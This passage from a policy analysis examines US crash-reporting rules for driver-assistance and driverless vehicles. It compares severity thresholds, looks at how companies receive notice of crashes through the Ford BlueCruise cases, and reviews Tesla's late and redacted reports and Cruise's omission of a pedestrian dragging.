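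The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators calls this an "at-fault filter", but it tests whether the taxi struck something rather than whether it was at fault. It therefore keeps a crash in which a taxi hits a car that has just cut in front of it, where the other driver is to blame, and drops the one in which the taxi braked for the plastic bag, where the taxi's software was the cause. A filter that tracked fault would be less of a problem, since it would keep the second crash and drop the first.

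The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) argued that minor rear-end crashes are early signs of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for no reason. It cited a 2021 study that found that other vehicles rear-ended automated ones at five times the national rate. It also cited NHTSA's investigations of phantom braking, but those concerned Level 2 driver-assistance systems, and the order never required reports of minor crashes involving them.

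Newer evidence is more reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers in the same areas. This weakens Virginia's argument but doesn't refute it, because the study compared only crashes serious enough to report to the police, and Virginia is concerned about lighter bumps. The researchers also had mileage only for Waymo, so the result may not hold for its competitors. Operators no longer have to file the reports that could settle whether driverless cars suffer unusually many light rear-end bumps.

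A severity threshold can also hide bad stopping places. Suppose a company's taxis regularly let passengers out just beyond a blind bend, and about once a month a passing driver clips a stopped taxi and does $600 of damage. Anyone who saw a year of these crashes together would notice the bend, but none does enough damage to be reportable.

NHTSA replies that companies must still report severe cases and that it has other sources of information. But few cases will be severe. In the IIHS study, only 14% of crashes were possibly serious enough to report to the police when the Level 4 vehicle was stopped, compared with 55% when it was travelling at 45 miles an hour or more. At that rate, about seven crashes would have to happen at the blind bend for NHTSA to see a serious one. It might hear sooner if one of them broke an expensive sensor and pushed the damage above $1,000.

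NHTSA is right that these crashes are mostly minor. But the harm in a rear-end crash depends largely on how fast the car behind was going, which has little to do with whether the taxi should have stopped there. Although severity is a reasonable guide to which crashes matter most to the victims, it is much less useful for finding the ones that reveal something about the software.

NHTSA could keep this information without requiring full reports. IIHS suggested a streamlined procedure for less severe crashes, if NHTSA wants them for finding defects. An operator could send a monthly list of these crashes, giving the place and time of each and whether its vehicle was braking, stopped or moving steadily. The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) suggested prioritizing incidents that disrupt the transport system, such as when a vehicle halts traffic, impedes an emergency crew or has to be moved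 by its operator. Reports of these incidents would reveal bad stopping places before anyone hit a taxi there, although NHTSA would first have to accept reports of events that are not crashes.

### Injury and damage in aviation

US aviation rules set a much higher bar. Under the federal definitions in § 830.2, an injury is serious if it meets any of these conditions:

- It requires more than 48 hours in hospital, beginning within seven days of the injury.
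- It breaks a bone, other than a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose.
- It causes severe bleeding, or damages nerves, muscles or tendons.
- It involves an internal organ.
- It involves second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5% of the body.

Under the aviation definition, a passenger who spends an hour in an emergency room and leaves with a bandage has no serious injury, but the same hospital trip after a car crash would satisfy NHTSA's General Order. The aviation definition describes the harm more accurately but takes longer to apply, because an operator may have to wait up to nine days to learn whether a hospital stay qualifies. NHTSA's cruder test suits a five-day deadline better.

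Aviation defines "substantial damage" by its effect on the aircraft, not by a sum of money. The damage must adversely affect the aircraft's structural strength, performance or flight characteristics, and must normally require major repair or replacement of the affected part. The definition excludes failure of or damage to a single engine, bent fairings or cowlings, dented skin, small punctures, ground damage to propeller or rotor blades, and damage to landing gear, wheels, tyres, flaps, engine accessories, brakes or wingtips. An airline could therefore lose an engine worth millions of dollars without suffering substantial damage, though it must still notify investigators of some engine failures because they are on a separate list of reportable incidents.

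A similar test for cars might be whether the crash affected the vehicle's steering, brakes or structure enough to need a major repair. This would exclude scratched bumpers however much they cost to fix, and inflation would not change the threshold. But operators would have to make an engineering judgement about each crash, and NHTSA would have to decide what to exclude. For example, damage to a lidar, the laser sensor that many driverless cars use to measure distances, might be considered minor because the part is bolted on, or major because the car can no longer detect its surroundings.

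### How thresholds drift, and how companies can game them

The $1,000 threshold depends on an estimate by the company that would have to file the report. NHTSA requires the estimate to be reasonable, but the order does not specify whether to use a dealer's quoted price or a fleet's cost of fitting a spare bumper in its own workshop. These two figures could easily fall on opposite sides of $1,000 for the same dent. An estimate of $950 is also hard for NHTSA to check, because the agency receives no report.

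Expensive parts distort the figure in the other direction. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that minor impacts can damage the costly sensors on driverless vehicles, which makes their crashes more likely to exceed a damage threshold. Carmakers make the same complaint. Two taxis could have identical minor collisions, and only the one with a sensor in its bumper would have a reportable crash. If the maker later moved that sensor to the roof, it would report fewer crashes even though its cars drove no differently. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the nature of the impact instead of relying on repair costs or towing, but three people had to read hundreds of narratives, and the team calls the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

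Inflation lowers the real value of any fixed dollar limit. If repair costs rise by 5% a year, damage that cost $784 to repair in 2025 will cost $1,000 in 2030, and operators will have to report crashes that used to fall below the limit. Cheaper sensors would have the opposite effect. Either way, the number of reports would change for reasons unrelated to safety. NHTSA could adjust the limit each year in line with repair prices, which would correct for inflation but not for cheaper sensors.

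Whether someone goes to a hospital depends on the injured person's choices. An American with poor insurance may refuse an ambulance because of the bill, so the same injury can be reportable for one victim and not for another. The order does not mention ambulances, so getting a ride to the emergency room from a friend presumably counts as being "transported to a hospital", but the company is less likely to hear about it. A visit to the family doctor doesn't count. A company representative at the scene could also try to avoid a report by offering to pay for a private clinic, and the motive would be hard to prove because the offer might be a kind one.

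Driverless vehicles weaken this criterion further because they often travel empty. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators supports the tow-away criterion because it works whether or not anyone was on board. However, the order doesn't define a tow-away, so if a company sends an employee to drive a damaged taxi back to the depot instead of having it towed, a five-day report may become a monthly one.

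The distinction between striking and being struck leaves similar room for judgment. In a low-speed sideswipe between two moving vehicles, the operator has to decide which one struck the other. If it decides that the other car did, and the damage is small, it doesn't have to file a report. There is no public evidence that companies have exploited any of these gaps, but exploiting most of them would leave little trace.

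### Ten crashes under three rules

The ten invented crashes below show what each threshold captures. In every case the system was engaged, the crash happened on a public road in the United States, and the company knows the facts. The injury-only rule is hypothetical and covers any crash that kills or injures someone, however slightly. The second column shows whether the automation actually played a part, which the company and NHTSA would not know at the time.

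| Crash | Automation played a part | 2023 rule | 2025 rule | Injury-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Level 2 car hits a stopped truck; air bag inflates and the driver goes to hospital | Yes | Report | Report | Report |
| 2. Level 2 car drifts into a ditch; a tow truck pulls it out | Yes | Report | No | No |
| 3. Level 2 car bumps the car ahead, whose driver has a sore neck but refuses an ambulance | Yes | No | No | Report |
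| 4. Level 2 car clips a cyclist, who grazes an elbow | Yes | Report | Report | Report |
| 5. Level 2 car scrapes a guardrail; $3,000 of damage, and the driver goes on home | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6. Driverless taxi hits a bollard; $400 of damage | Yes | Report | Report | No |
| 7. Another car hits a driverless taxi at a red light; $500 of damage | No | Report | No | No |
| 8. Driverless taxi brakes for a plastic bag and the car behind hits it; $700 of damage | Yes | Report | No | No |
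| 9. Driverless taxi stops in a traffic lane and a van hits it; $4,000 of damage to a sensor | Yes | Report | Report | No |
| 10. Another car nudges a driverless taxi at a red light; a rider sprains a wrist, with no damage | No | Report | No | Report |
| **Total reports** | | **8** | **4** | **4** |

The 2023 rule produces eight reports, six on crashes in which the automation played a part and two on coincidental crashes. The 2025 rule removes both coincidental reports, as NHTSA intended, but it also removes the reports on the car in the ditch and the taxi that braked for a plastic bag.

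The injury-only rule also produces four reports, but only two match those under the 2025 rule. It includes the driver with the sore neck, whom both versions of the General Order miss, but omits the taxi that hit the bollard and the one that stopped in a traffic lane. An injury-only rule would be especially unsuitable for driverless vehicles because empty taxis could collide repeatedly without injuring anyone.

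None of the three rules requires a report of the guardrail scrape, although the car steered itself into the barrier and did more damage than most of the others. NHTSA has never used repair cost to decide which Level 2 crashes must be reported. A repair-cost threshold would require many reports of ordinary scrapes, which carmakers often have no way of knowing about.

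## Notice: what a company must know before it has to report

A carmaker can apply a severity threshold only to crashes it has heard about. Under the General Order, its duty to report begins when it receives notice, meaning information about the crash. NHTSA defines notice so broadly that one unverified complaint is enough. But the order does not require carmakers to find out about their crashes, so a company that receives no information has no duty to report.

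### What NHTSA counts as notice

NHTSA's General Order counts information "from any internal or external source and in any form" as notice, whether it is electronic, written or spoken. Its examples include reports from the vehicle itself, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. The order states that this definition is broader than the one in the early warning regulations, which limit notice to documents from outside the company and exclude news articles. A customer's phone call therefore counts only under the General Order.

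Information can count as notice even if it turns out to be false. If a lawyer writes to a carmaker claiming that a client's air bag inflated while the car was steering itself, the carmaker's five days to report start when the letter arrives, even if the company doubts the claim. It must then file whatever information it has, explain why the rest is missing, and send an update if it learns more. A weekend does not extend the five days, although it does extend the deadline for monthly reports. When the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for five business days instead, NHTSA replied that companies could file early.

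A company often learns about a crash in pieces. If a Level 2 driver tells the carmaker in March that she hit a fence, and adds in May that an ambulance took her to hospital, the five days run from May, because only then does the company know of a reportable harm. The deadline is less clear when the missing piece is whether the system was on. Under the definition, a company has notice of a crash, or of a harm such as an air bag deployment, when it learns the relevant facts, but the definition does not mention engagement. This could mean that a carmaker that hears of an air bag deployment has notice at once and has five days to find out whether the system was on. Or the deadline could run from notice of an incident that meets every criterion, including engagement, so a carmaker that has heard nothing about the system can wait. The wording of the reporting requirement fits the second reading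 slightly better, but that reading weakens the rule, because many customers who call about a crash will not think to mention the system.

The Alliance complains that its members have to check every crash they hear of, which suggests that carmakers act as if the first reading is at least partly right. The larger gap is in crashes that carmakers never learn about.

### Two fatal crashes that Ford heard about late

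The clearest example is a pair of crashes in early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both, and its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford learned of each.

On the night of February 24, a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was travelling at about 75 miles an hour, and neither its driver nor the car braked. The Mach-E's driver told police at the scene that BlueCruise had been on. Ford found out 13 days later, on March 8, because the driver wrote about the crash on a forum for Mach-E owners that Ford's staff monitor. The next day Ford obtained the police report and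 filed its own report with NHTSA.

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Another Mach-E using BlueCruise, also going over 70 miles an hour, hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota, apparently to help. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The Ford driver, who had been drinking, told police that her car was in "auto drive" mode. A month later, a state police officer asked the NTSB whether it had any experience with BlueCruise, and the NTSB contacted Ford. Ford learned of the crash on April 4, 32 days after it happened, and then reported it.

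At the time, companies had to report a fatal crash within one day of notice. If Ford first had notice when the NTSB says it learned of the crash, its San Antonio report was on time even though it arrived two weeks after the death. Police in both cities knew within hours that automation might be involved, but the order does not require them to tell the carmaker.

Ford, however, had its own information from telemetry, the data its cars send over a mobile network. Drivers must agree to share data when they first activate BlueCruise, though they can opt out later. One telemetry programme records driving data every second on approved highways. It captured part of the San Antonio trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash, and none of the Philadelphia trip. In another programme, a limited number of randomly selected cars send a short record whenever the system that watches the driver's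 eyes changes state. Both crashed cars were in that programme. Eight seconds before the San Antonio impact, it recorded a warning to the driver, who was using BlueCruise hands-free. The last record from the Philadelphia car, 23 seconds before impact, also showed hands-free driving.

Ford's telemetry showed that BlueCruise was in use within 30 seconds of both crashes, which meets the attribution window's requirement. But it did not show that either car had crashed. The NTSB found that the telemetry programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as air bag deployment, because Ford had designed them to evaluate BlueCruise and not to find reportable crashes.

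A third source, Ford's 911 Assist, did carry news of a crash. This feature calls for help through the driver's paired phone after a crash, but it is off by default. In San Antonio it made no call. In Philadelphia it started calling two seconds after impact and got through after several attempts, about seven minutes later. The operator would have heard a recorded message that a Mach-E had been in a frontal crash at 64 miles an hour and that its air bags had deployed. The NTSB could not confirm that Philadelphia's emergency services received the call, which may have gone to a centre across the river in New Jersey. Ford also received the crash data, but with no indication of whether BlueCruise was on.

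For the Philadelphia crash, Ford seems to have had one set of data showing that the air bags had deployed and another showing that the driver had been using BlueCruise 23 seconds earlier, but nobody had connected them. The order's definition of notice covers electronic information from any internal source and lists "vehicle reports" among its examples. On a strict reading, Ford could have had notice as soon as it held both records, which may have been weeks before the NTSB called. The NTSB did not take this view and gives April 4 as the date Ford learned of the crash. A carmaker would reply that data nobody has read is not knowledge, but the order requires only that the company has received the information.

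### Where Ford's reports come from

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB sorted them by how Ford learned of each crash and by whether Ford filed them before or after it reported the two fatal crashes.

| How Ford learned of the crash | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Complaint to NHTSA by a vehicle owner | 1 | 1 |
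| Telemetry | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving systems | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's own test operation | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| **Total** | **17** | **18** |

None of the 24 reports with a known source describes a customer's crash that Ford learned of through telemetry alone. Two of them list telemetry, but one was for a crash involving a pickup truck that Ford was using to test a system still in development. According to the description in the other, the driver told Ford about the crash.

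Ford searches complaints to NHTSA, the news and social media for reportable crashes, and at least 92% of its leads come through a Ford company that handles insurance services. It looks into the 8% to 14% of incidents it receives that it judges potentially relevant. But this search depends on someone making a claim, complaining or posting online. A driver who blames himself, or who does not want his insurer to know that he was looking at a screen, may do none of these.

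Ford filed reports about twice as often after May 2024, at nearly one a month compared with one every two months before. The counts cannot show whether Ford became better at finding crashes or simply had more customers using BlueCruise.

### Why better detection makes a carmaker look worse

Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes over the same period, about 85% of the national total. The next two carmakers reported 99 and 60, and the other 17, including Ford, reported no more than about 35 each. Tesla listed telemetry as the source for 83% of its reports.

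Suppose two carmakers sell the same number of identical cars, and each fleet has 200 reportable crashes a year. One maker's cars send a message whenever an air bag inflates, and it learns of 160 crashes. The other waits for customers to call and learns of 20. Both obey the order, but the first appears eight times as dangerous. If it had left the air bag signal out of its telemetry, it would have looked safer and had less paperwork. No one has shown that a carmaker has left the signal out on purpose, but a company that neglects to add it gets the same benefit.

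Differences in detection do not fully explain why Tesla reported more crashes than its rivals. If 17% of Tesla's reports came from sources other than telemetry, that is about 415 crashes, more than four times as many as the next carmaker reported from all sources. NHTSA also concluded in its 2024 analysis of Autopilot that telemetry did not fully account for the gap. It found that most of the rival carmakers it questioned relied mainly on customers' claims. It reviewed how the crashes happened rather than comparing the companies by report counts alone. The remaining difference may partly reflect how many Teslas have Level 2 systems and how often drivers use them. Any ranking of carmakers by these counts would first have to adjust for detection.

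Tesla also misses some crashes. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives data only if the car has a mobile signal and the antenna survives the crash. The cars mostly send crash data only after an explosive charge has fired to inflate an air bag, tighten a seat belt or lift the hood to protect a pedestrian. NHTSA calculated that air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Its investigators found Autopilot crashes, some of them apparently serious, that Tesla's telemetry had not detected.

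This affects which crashes NHTSA learns about as well as how many. A car can hit a motorcyclist or send its driver to hospital without deploying an air bag, and the order requires a report of either crash. But a carmaker that relies on air bag signals will learn of these crashes only if someone tells it. Air bag deployment may lead the reporting criteria because it is the most common serious outcome, or because it is the one that cars can report by themselves.

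### Tesla's late reports

Even a company with good telemetry may fail to read it in time. On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the General Order after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them (NHTSA, *Opening Resume*, 2025). Tesla had submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. NHTSA said the delays appeared to come from a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

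In October NHTSA sent Tesla a list of more than a hundred reports and asked for an explanation of each (NHTSA, 2025). The letter shows how much can go wrong between a crash and a report. NHTSA asked for a chronology of every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, including failures in the software that searches Tesla's databases, and asked about faults in the cars' communication modules. Tesla had given "Internal Data Process Review" as its source for some reports, and NHTSA asked what that meant and when an employee first learned of each crash.

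These faults have different consequences under the definition of notice. If a broken module kept a car from sending its data, Tesla's duty to report had not begun, unless it heard of the crash some other way. If the data reached Tesla but a faulty search failed to find it, Tesla had arguably received the information on the day it arrived, and its report was late. That distinction is defensible, since a company can repair its own database more easily than a damaged car. But it also means that a carmaker can avoid this kind of late report, and the penalties that accrue each day, by not collecting crash data.

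NHTSA also asked what Tesla does when a lawsuit or complaint makes an allegation that Tesla's telemetry does not support. Suppose a driver's family claims that Autopilot was on, but the car's log shows that the driver switched it off four minutes before the crash. If the log is right, the crash is not reportable. But the order counts alleged facts so that the company cannot settle such disputes privately. If the company trusts a log that is wrong and does not report the crash, NHTSA will never see the case. It would be safer to report the crash and describe what the log shows. As an example, the letter asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that, according to a newspaper, Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver.

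Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025. *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a blog post by the Tesla parts seller TParts, listed the audit among five federal investigations of the company that remained open after April 3, 2026.

### When a device maker "becomes aware"

Under US medical device rules, the reporting period starts when the manufacturer "becomes aware" of a reportable event. Under 21 CFR 803.3, this happens once any employee, whether or not they work in the safety department, has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. If a surgeon tells a sales representative that a pump injured a patient, the manufacturer's 30 days start with that conversation.

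The rule is different for the most urgent reports, which are due within five working days when a manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The five days start when an employee with suitable responsibilities, such as managing technical staff or collecting adverse event reports, becomes aware of the need to act. That awareness can come from a trend analysis of the manufacturer's own data, even if no single report is alarming.

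Under the device rule, a company has to report only after a person learns of the incident, while under NHTSA's General Order it is enough for the company to receive the information. The difference hardly mattered when news of an injury came by letter, because somebody opened the letter, but it matters for products that send reports automatically. If a hospital's AI tool sends its maker an error log that no employee reads, the maker could argue under the device rule that it is not yet aware of the incident. A carmaker in the same position would have a much weaker argument under the General Order. The European rules for Level 2 cars and the 15-day deadline in Article 73 of the AI Act also use "becomes aware", so they leave room for the same argument as the device rule.

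Device makers have to do more than carmakers once they are aware of an event. They must investigate each event and give the FDA any information they could obtain by contacting the hospital or testing the device. The General Order requires a carmaker to file what it has and update its report if it learns more.

Clear rules about when a company counts as aware of an incident do not guarantee that it will report on time. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them by the deadline, 30 days after receiving the information. Another 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The rest had missing or unusable dates. About 16% of the reports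 with usable dates were late, and three manufacturers filed more than half of the late ones.

Late reports are concentrated in a few companies, which suggests that much of the lateness comes from particular firms' systems and habits, as it may have with Tesla, and not from a general difficulty in meeting the deadline. But the study probably understates how long the FDA waits to hear of an injury, because it counts from the date the manufacturer gives for receiving the information. Counted this way, Ford's San Antonio report would be one day old, and the 13 days before Ford saw the forum post would be left out.

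### A duty to look

In its comments to NHTSA in May 2026, Consumer Reports called the reliance on notice a significant weakness. It argued that carmakers can avoid reporting by saying they do not collect crash data, while many use data from the same cars to improve their products, and it cited Ford as an example. It proposed that a manufacturer with "the technical capability to receive data or monitor the performance of its vehicles" should have a duty to identify and report crashes.

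NHTSA kept its definition later that month. It pointed out that notice can come from any source, so a company cannot ignore a lawsuit because its telemetry shows nothing. This does not answer the objection that some companies have neither telemetry nor outside notice such as a lawsuit. NHTSA added that it checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. These checks are useful but would have been slow to find the Ford crashes. Federal officials learned of the Philadelphia crash because a state police officer happened to ask the NTSB for advice.

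In letters of April 14, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require every new car with a Level 2 system to have telemetry that notifies the manufacturer of crashes meeting the order's reporting criteria (recommendation H-26-2). It also recommended that cars record whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or had refused to engage, what warnings the driver received and whether any parts had failed (H-26-3).

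A carmaker that learns of a crash may still be unable to tell whether its system was on if the car did not record it. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored BlueCruise's data recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost power, although its hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived. Investigators needed Ford's help and special tools to read the other modules. US rules for the "black box" recorders in nearly all new cars do not require them to store anything about Level 2 systems. In 2024 NHTSA extended the period before a crash that the recorders must cover from five seconds to 20, ten seconds short of the 30-second attribution window. European rules require recorders to store the state of a car's safety systems for the full 30 seconds. NHTSA had planned to consider adding Level 2 data to the US requirements but dropped the idea in 2025. The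 NTSB had been asking for something similar since 2017.

The NTSB's telemetry proposal cannot work quite as written, because a car's sensors cannot detect whether anyone went to hospital and may miss a light collision with a cyclist. Carmakers would need to set the trigger at any significant impact, which is below the reporting threshold, and then find out whether anyone was injured.

Consumer Reports' proposal would cover cars already on the road, but it is vague about what counts as a technical capability. Ford could learn from its cars that BlueCruise was on, and from some of them that an air bag had deployed. Ford and NHTSA would dispute whether that amounts to the capability to detect BlueCruise crashes. A duty based on capability also rewards companies for removing the capability or never adding it. The NTSB's approach avoids this by giving carmakers no choice about including it, though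 it would take many years to reach most of the cars in use.

NHTSA could impose a more modest duty sooner by stating that a carmaker has notice of whatever its own data shows and requiring it to compare its crash data with its Level 2 data every few days. This would probably have identified the Philadelphia crash within a week, but not the San Antonio crash, because 911 Assist made no call. It also would not help with cars that send no data.

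The industry's main objection is the burden. The Alliance filed its comments on the same day as Consumer Reports, so it was not responding to this proposal, but its complaint about screening some 18,000 claims and notices a year applies here too. First accounts are often ambiguous, so companies have to keep checking for new information. The Alliance also thinks a duty covering most new cars should be set by regulation, after public comment, rather than by order.

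The Alliance is right that NHTSA's burden estimate allows time for filing reports but none for screening crashes that turn out not to be reportable. If screening a claim took half an hour on average, 18,000 claims would take 9,000 hours, increasing NHTSA's total for the whole order by almost half. But the Alliance acknowledges that many of those claims did not involve cars with driver assistance. If Ford's experience is typical, only one in seven to one in twelve would need a closer look.

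Better telemetry would also make the screening easier. Companies have to read ambiguous claims because they do not know whether the system was on. If each car reported an impact and how many seconds had passed since its Level 2 system was last engaged, a computer could clear most claims without anyone reading them. The savings would grow as Level 2 systems spread, which the Alliance expects to increase the burden. The equipment is already available. The NTSB notes that 16 carmakers offer automatic crash notification free on at least some 2024 models, typically for five years, and that the European Union has required it since 2018. The remaining costs are keeping old cars connected after the free period ends and handling crash messages that turn out to be unimportant.

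Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. A duty to monitor could encourage carmakers to track every customer all the time, and some owners would reasonably refuse. The reporting rule does not need that much data. For most cases, it would be enough for the car to send a message only after an impact, giving its identity, the time and place, whether the air bags deployed and when the system was last on. This would reveal nothing about ordinary trips.

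For older cars without such a link, the police may be the most promising source. Both Ford drivers told officers at the scene that their cars had been driving themselves in some sense. If state crash forms had a standard box for this and states sent the forms to NHTSA, the agency could forward them to the manufacturer, whose deadline would then begin. Some drivers would lie or not know, but Ford would have learned of the San Antonio crash without a forum post.

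## Misfiled, incomplete and redacted reports, and the incentives behind them

A company that reports a crash on time can still hide what happened by leaving out facts, claiming parts of the report as trade secrets or filing it under the wrong kind of system. Companies have done all three under the General Order. The evidence of intent is strongest for omission, because one company has admitted it to prosecutors.

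### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software did not detect her under it, so the taxi set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Under the version of the order then in force, Cruise had to report the crash within one day and again on the tenth day. The form asked for a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order* with Cruise, the company did not mention the dragging in its October 3 or October 11 report. It first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on November 3.

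NHTSA could have seen the dragging anyway, because Cruise sent it a video on October 3, shortly before filing the first report. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and GM, reading more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers found that more than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed any officials. The video also helps to explain the omission, because Cruise planned to play it and answer whatever questions came up. In the online meeting with NHTSA, a bad internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

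The written reports omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. A paralegal drafted the first one, and a deputy general counsel and the communications director approved it. The government affairs team asked for changes, including describing the other car as "deflecting" the pedestrian instead of "launching" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Before the ten-day report, a paralegal asked three colleagues for updates, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, referring to her condition, and Cruise told NHTSA that it had nothing to add.

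Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that any employee intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. This conclusion calls for some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but left out GM's altogether. Some of the messages the firm found are also a reason for caution. After a meeting with California officials, one employee wrote that no regulator had "really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian". Another thought Cruise was lucky that nobody had asked.

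In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This account is much harsher than Quinn Emanuel's, but the admission is weaker evidence than a verdict because Cruise made it in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it kept the terms for three years. The prosecutors also charged the company, whereas Quinn Emanuel was asking about individual employees.

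The most likely explanation is somewhere between the two. A company trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA probably would not have sent the video the same day. But several people noticed that officials had missed the dragging and decided not to point it out.

A free-text narrative makes it easy to leave out a fact without stating anything false. If the form had included a question about whether the vehicle moved again after the first impact, Cruise would have had to answer "yes" or lie.

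### What the omission cost

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's permit for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

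The CPUC, which regulates paid rides in California, fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, the most the commission could impose, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and in January 2024 a CPUC judge told the company to explain why it should not pay more.

NHTSA did not explain how it arrived at $1.5 million. Each day of a violation counts separately, and Cruise's two reports were incomplete for 31 and 23 days. At the current maximum rate, those 54 days come to just over $1.5 million. The match may be a coincidence, since the rate was probably a little lower at the time and the settlement covered other reports too.

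Those other reports suggest that the omission was not a one-off. Cruise reviewed everything it had filed under the order and amended four more reports with details about what its automation had done. All four covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries. In return for the penalty and the new obligations, NHTSA agreed to release Cruise from civil penalties for every report it had filed up to then.

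The settlement also gave NHTSA information it does not get from other companies. Cruise agreed to report every 90 days on its software updates, its cars' traffic violations, and the number of vehicles and miles driven in each postal area.

These fines total about $2.1 million, and losing the California permit probably hurt Cruise more. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permit because of both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging at their meeting, so it is impossible to say how much of the damage came from the nondisclosure alone. NHTSA can't make an equivalent threat, because carmakers and taxi operators don't need a federal permit that it could suspend.

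### Narratives the public cannot read

A company can also withhold parts of a full and truthful report from the public, though NHTSA still receives the whole text. Companies may claim three fields on the form as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company must bracket the words it wants hidden. It must also send NHTSA a certificate and a letter justifying the claim.

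NHTSA tells companies to keep confidentiality claims narrow. But once a company has filed a proper request, the agency withholds the text until its chief counsel rules on it, so even an excessive claim keeps information from the public temporarily.

For the rest of the form, NHTSA warns companies that it intends to publish what they send and gives them no assurance of confidentiality. The order cites *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court protected commercial information that its owner had kept private and had given to the government under an assurance of privacy. Without that assurance, a company will find it much harder to object to publication later.

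Tesla uses the exceptions far more than other carmakers do. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, by the trade news site Electrek (updated October 2026), found redacted narratives in 99.9% of Tesla's Level 2 reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, so the public cannot read what happened in most reported Level 2 crashes.

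Tesla used to redact the crash narratives for its driverless taxis, and was the only ADS operator to redact all of them. In May 2026 it refiled all 17 reports without the redactions, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In seven of the crashes, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the Tesla hit something fixed or parked, such as a chain, a pole or a kerb. The other two involved a dog and a car reversing in a car park.

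Remote workers were driving in two of the eight crashes with fixed or parked objects, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* led with these. In July 2025 a remote worker took over a taxi that would not move and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another drove a taxi into a construction barricade. A count of crashes could not have shown that remote workers were driving, which matters when judging the technology because they are the backup when the software gets stuck.

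These narratives give little reason to suspect that Tesla was hiding something terrible. One person went to hospital with a minor injury after another driver hit the taxi from behind. Tesla said it kept the information secret because competitors could use it to assess its progress, which would cost Tesla money. That is plausible for a software version, but a competitor would probably learn little from the fact that a bus scraped a stationary car. Tesla put the same redaction notice in every report, so it seems to have followed a blanket policy rather than made decisions about particular crashes.

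The Level 2 narratives are still redacted, and the stakes there are higher. Electrek has matched nine redacted reports to fatal crashes by comparing the city, month, vehicle and time with local news stories. The original coverage did not mention driver assistance in any of the nine. In two of the crashes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a Tesla was stopped in a live motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. Someone reading only the news stories would have had no reason to connect the two.

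The matches do not show that the software caused any of these deaths. Electrek describes the system as engaged in each crash, but under the General Order that can mean it was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the driver may have been in control by the time of impact. The hidden narratives might show whether the software was at fault in some cases, which is a good reason to publish them.

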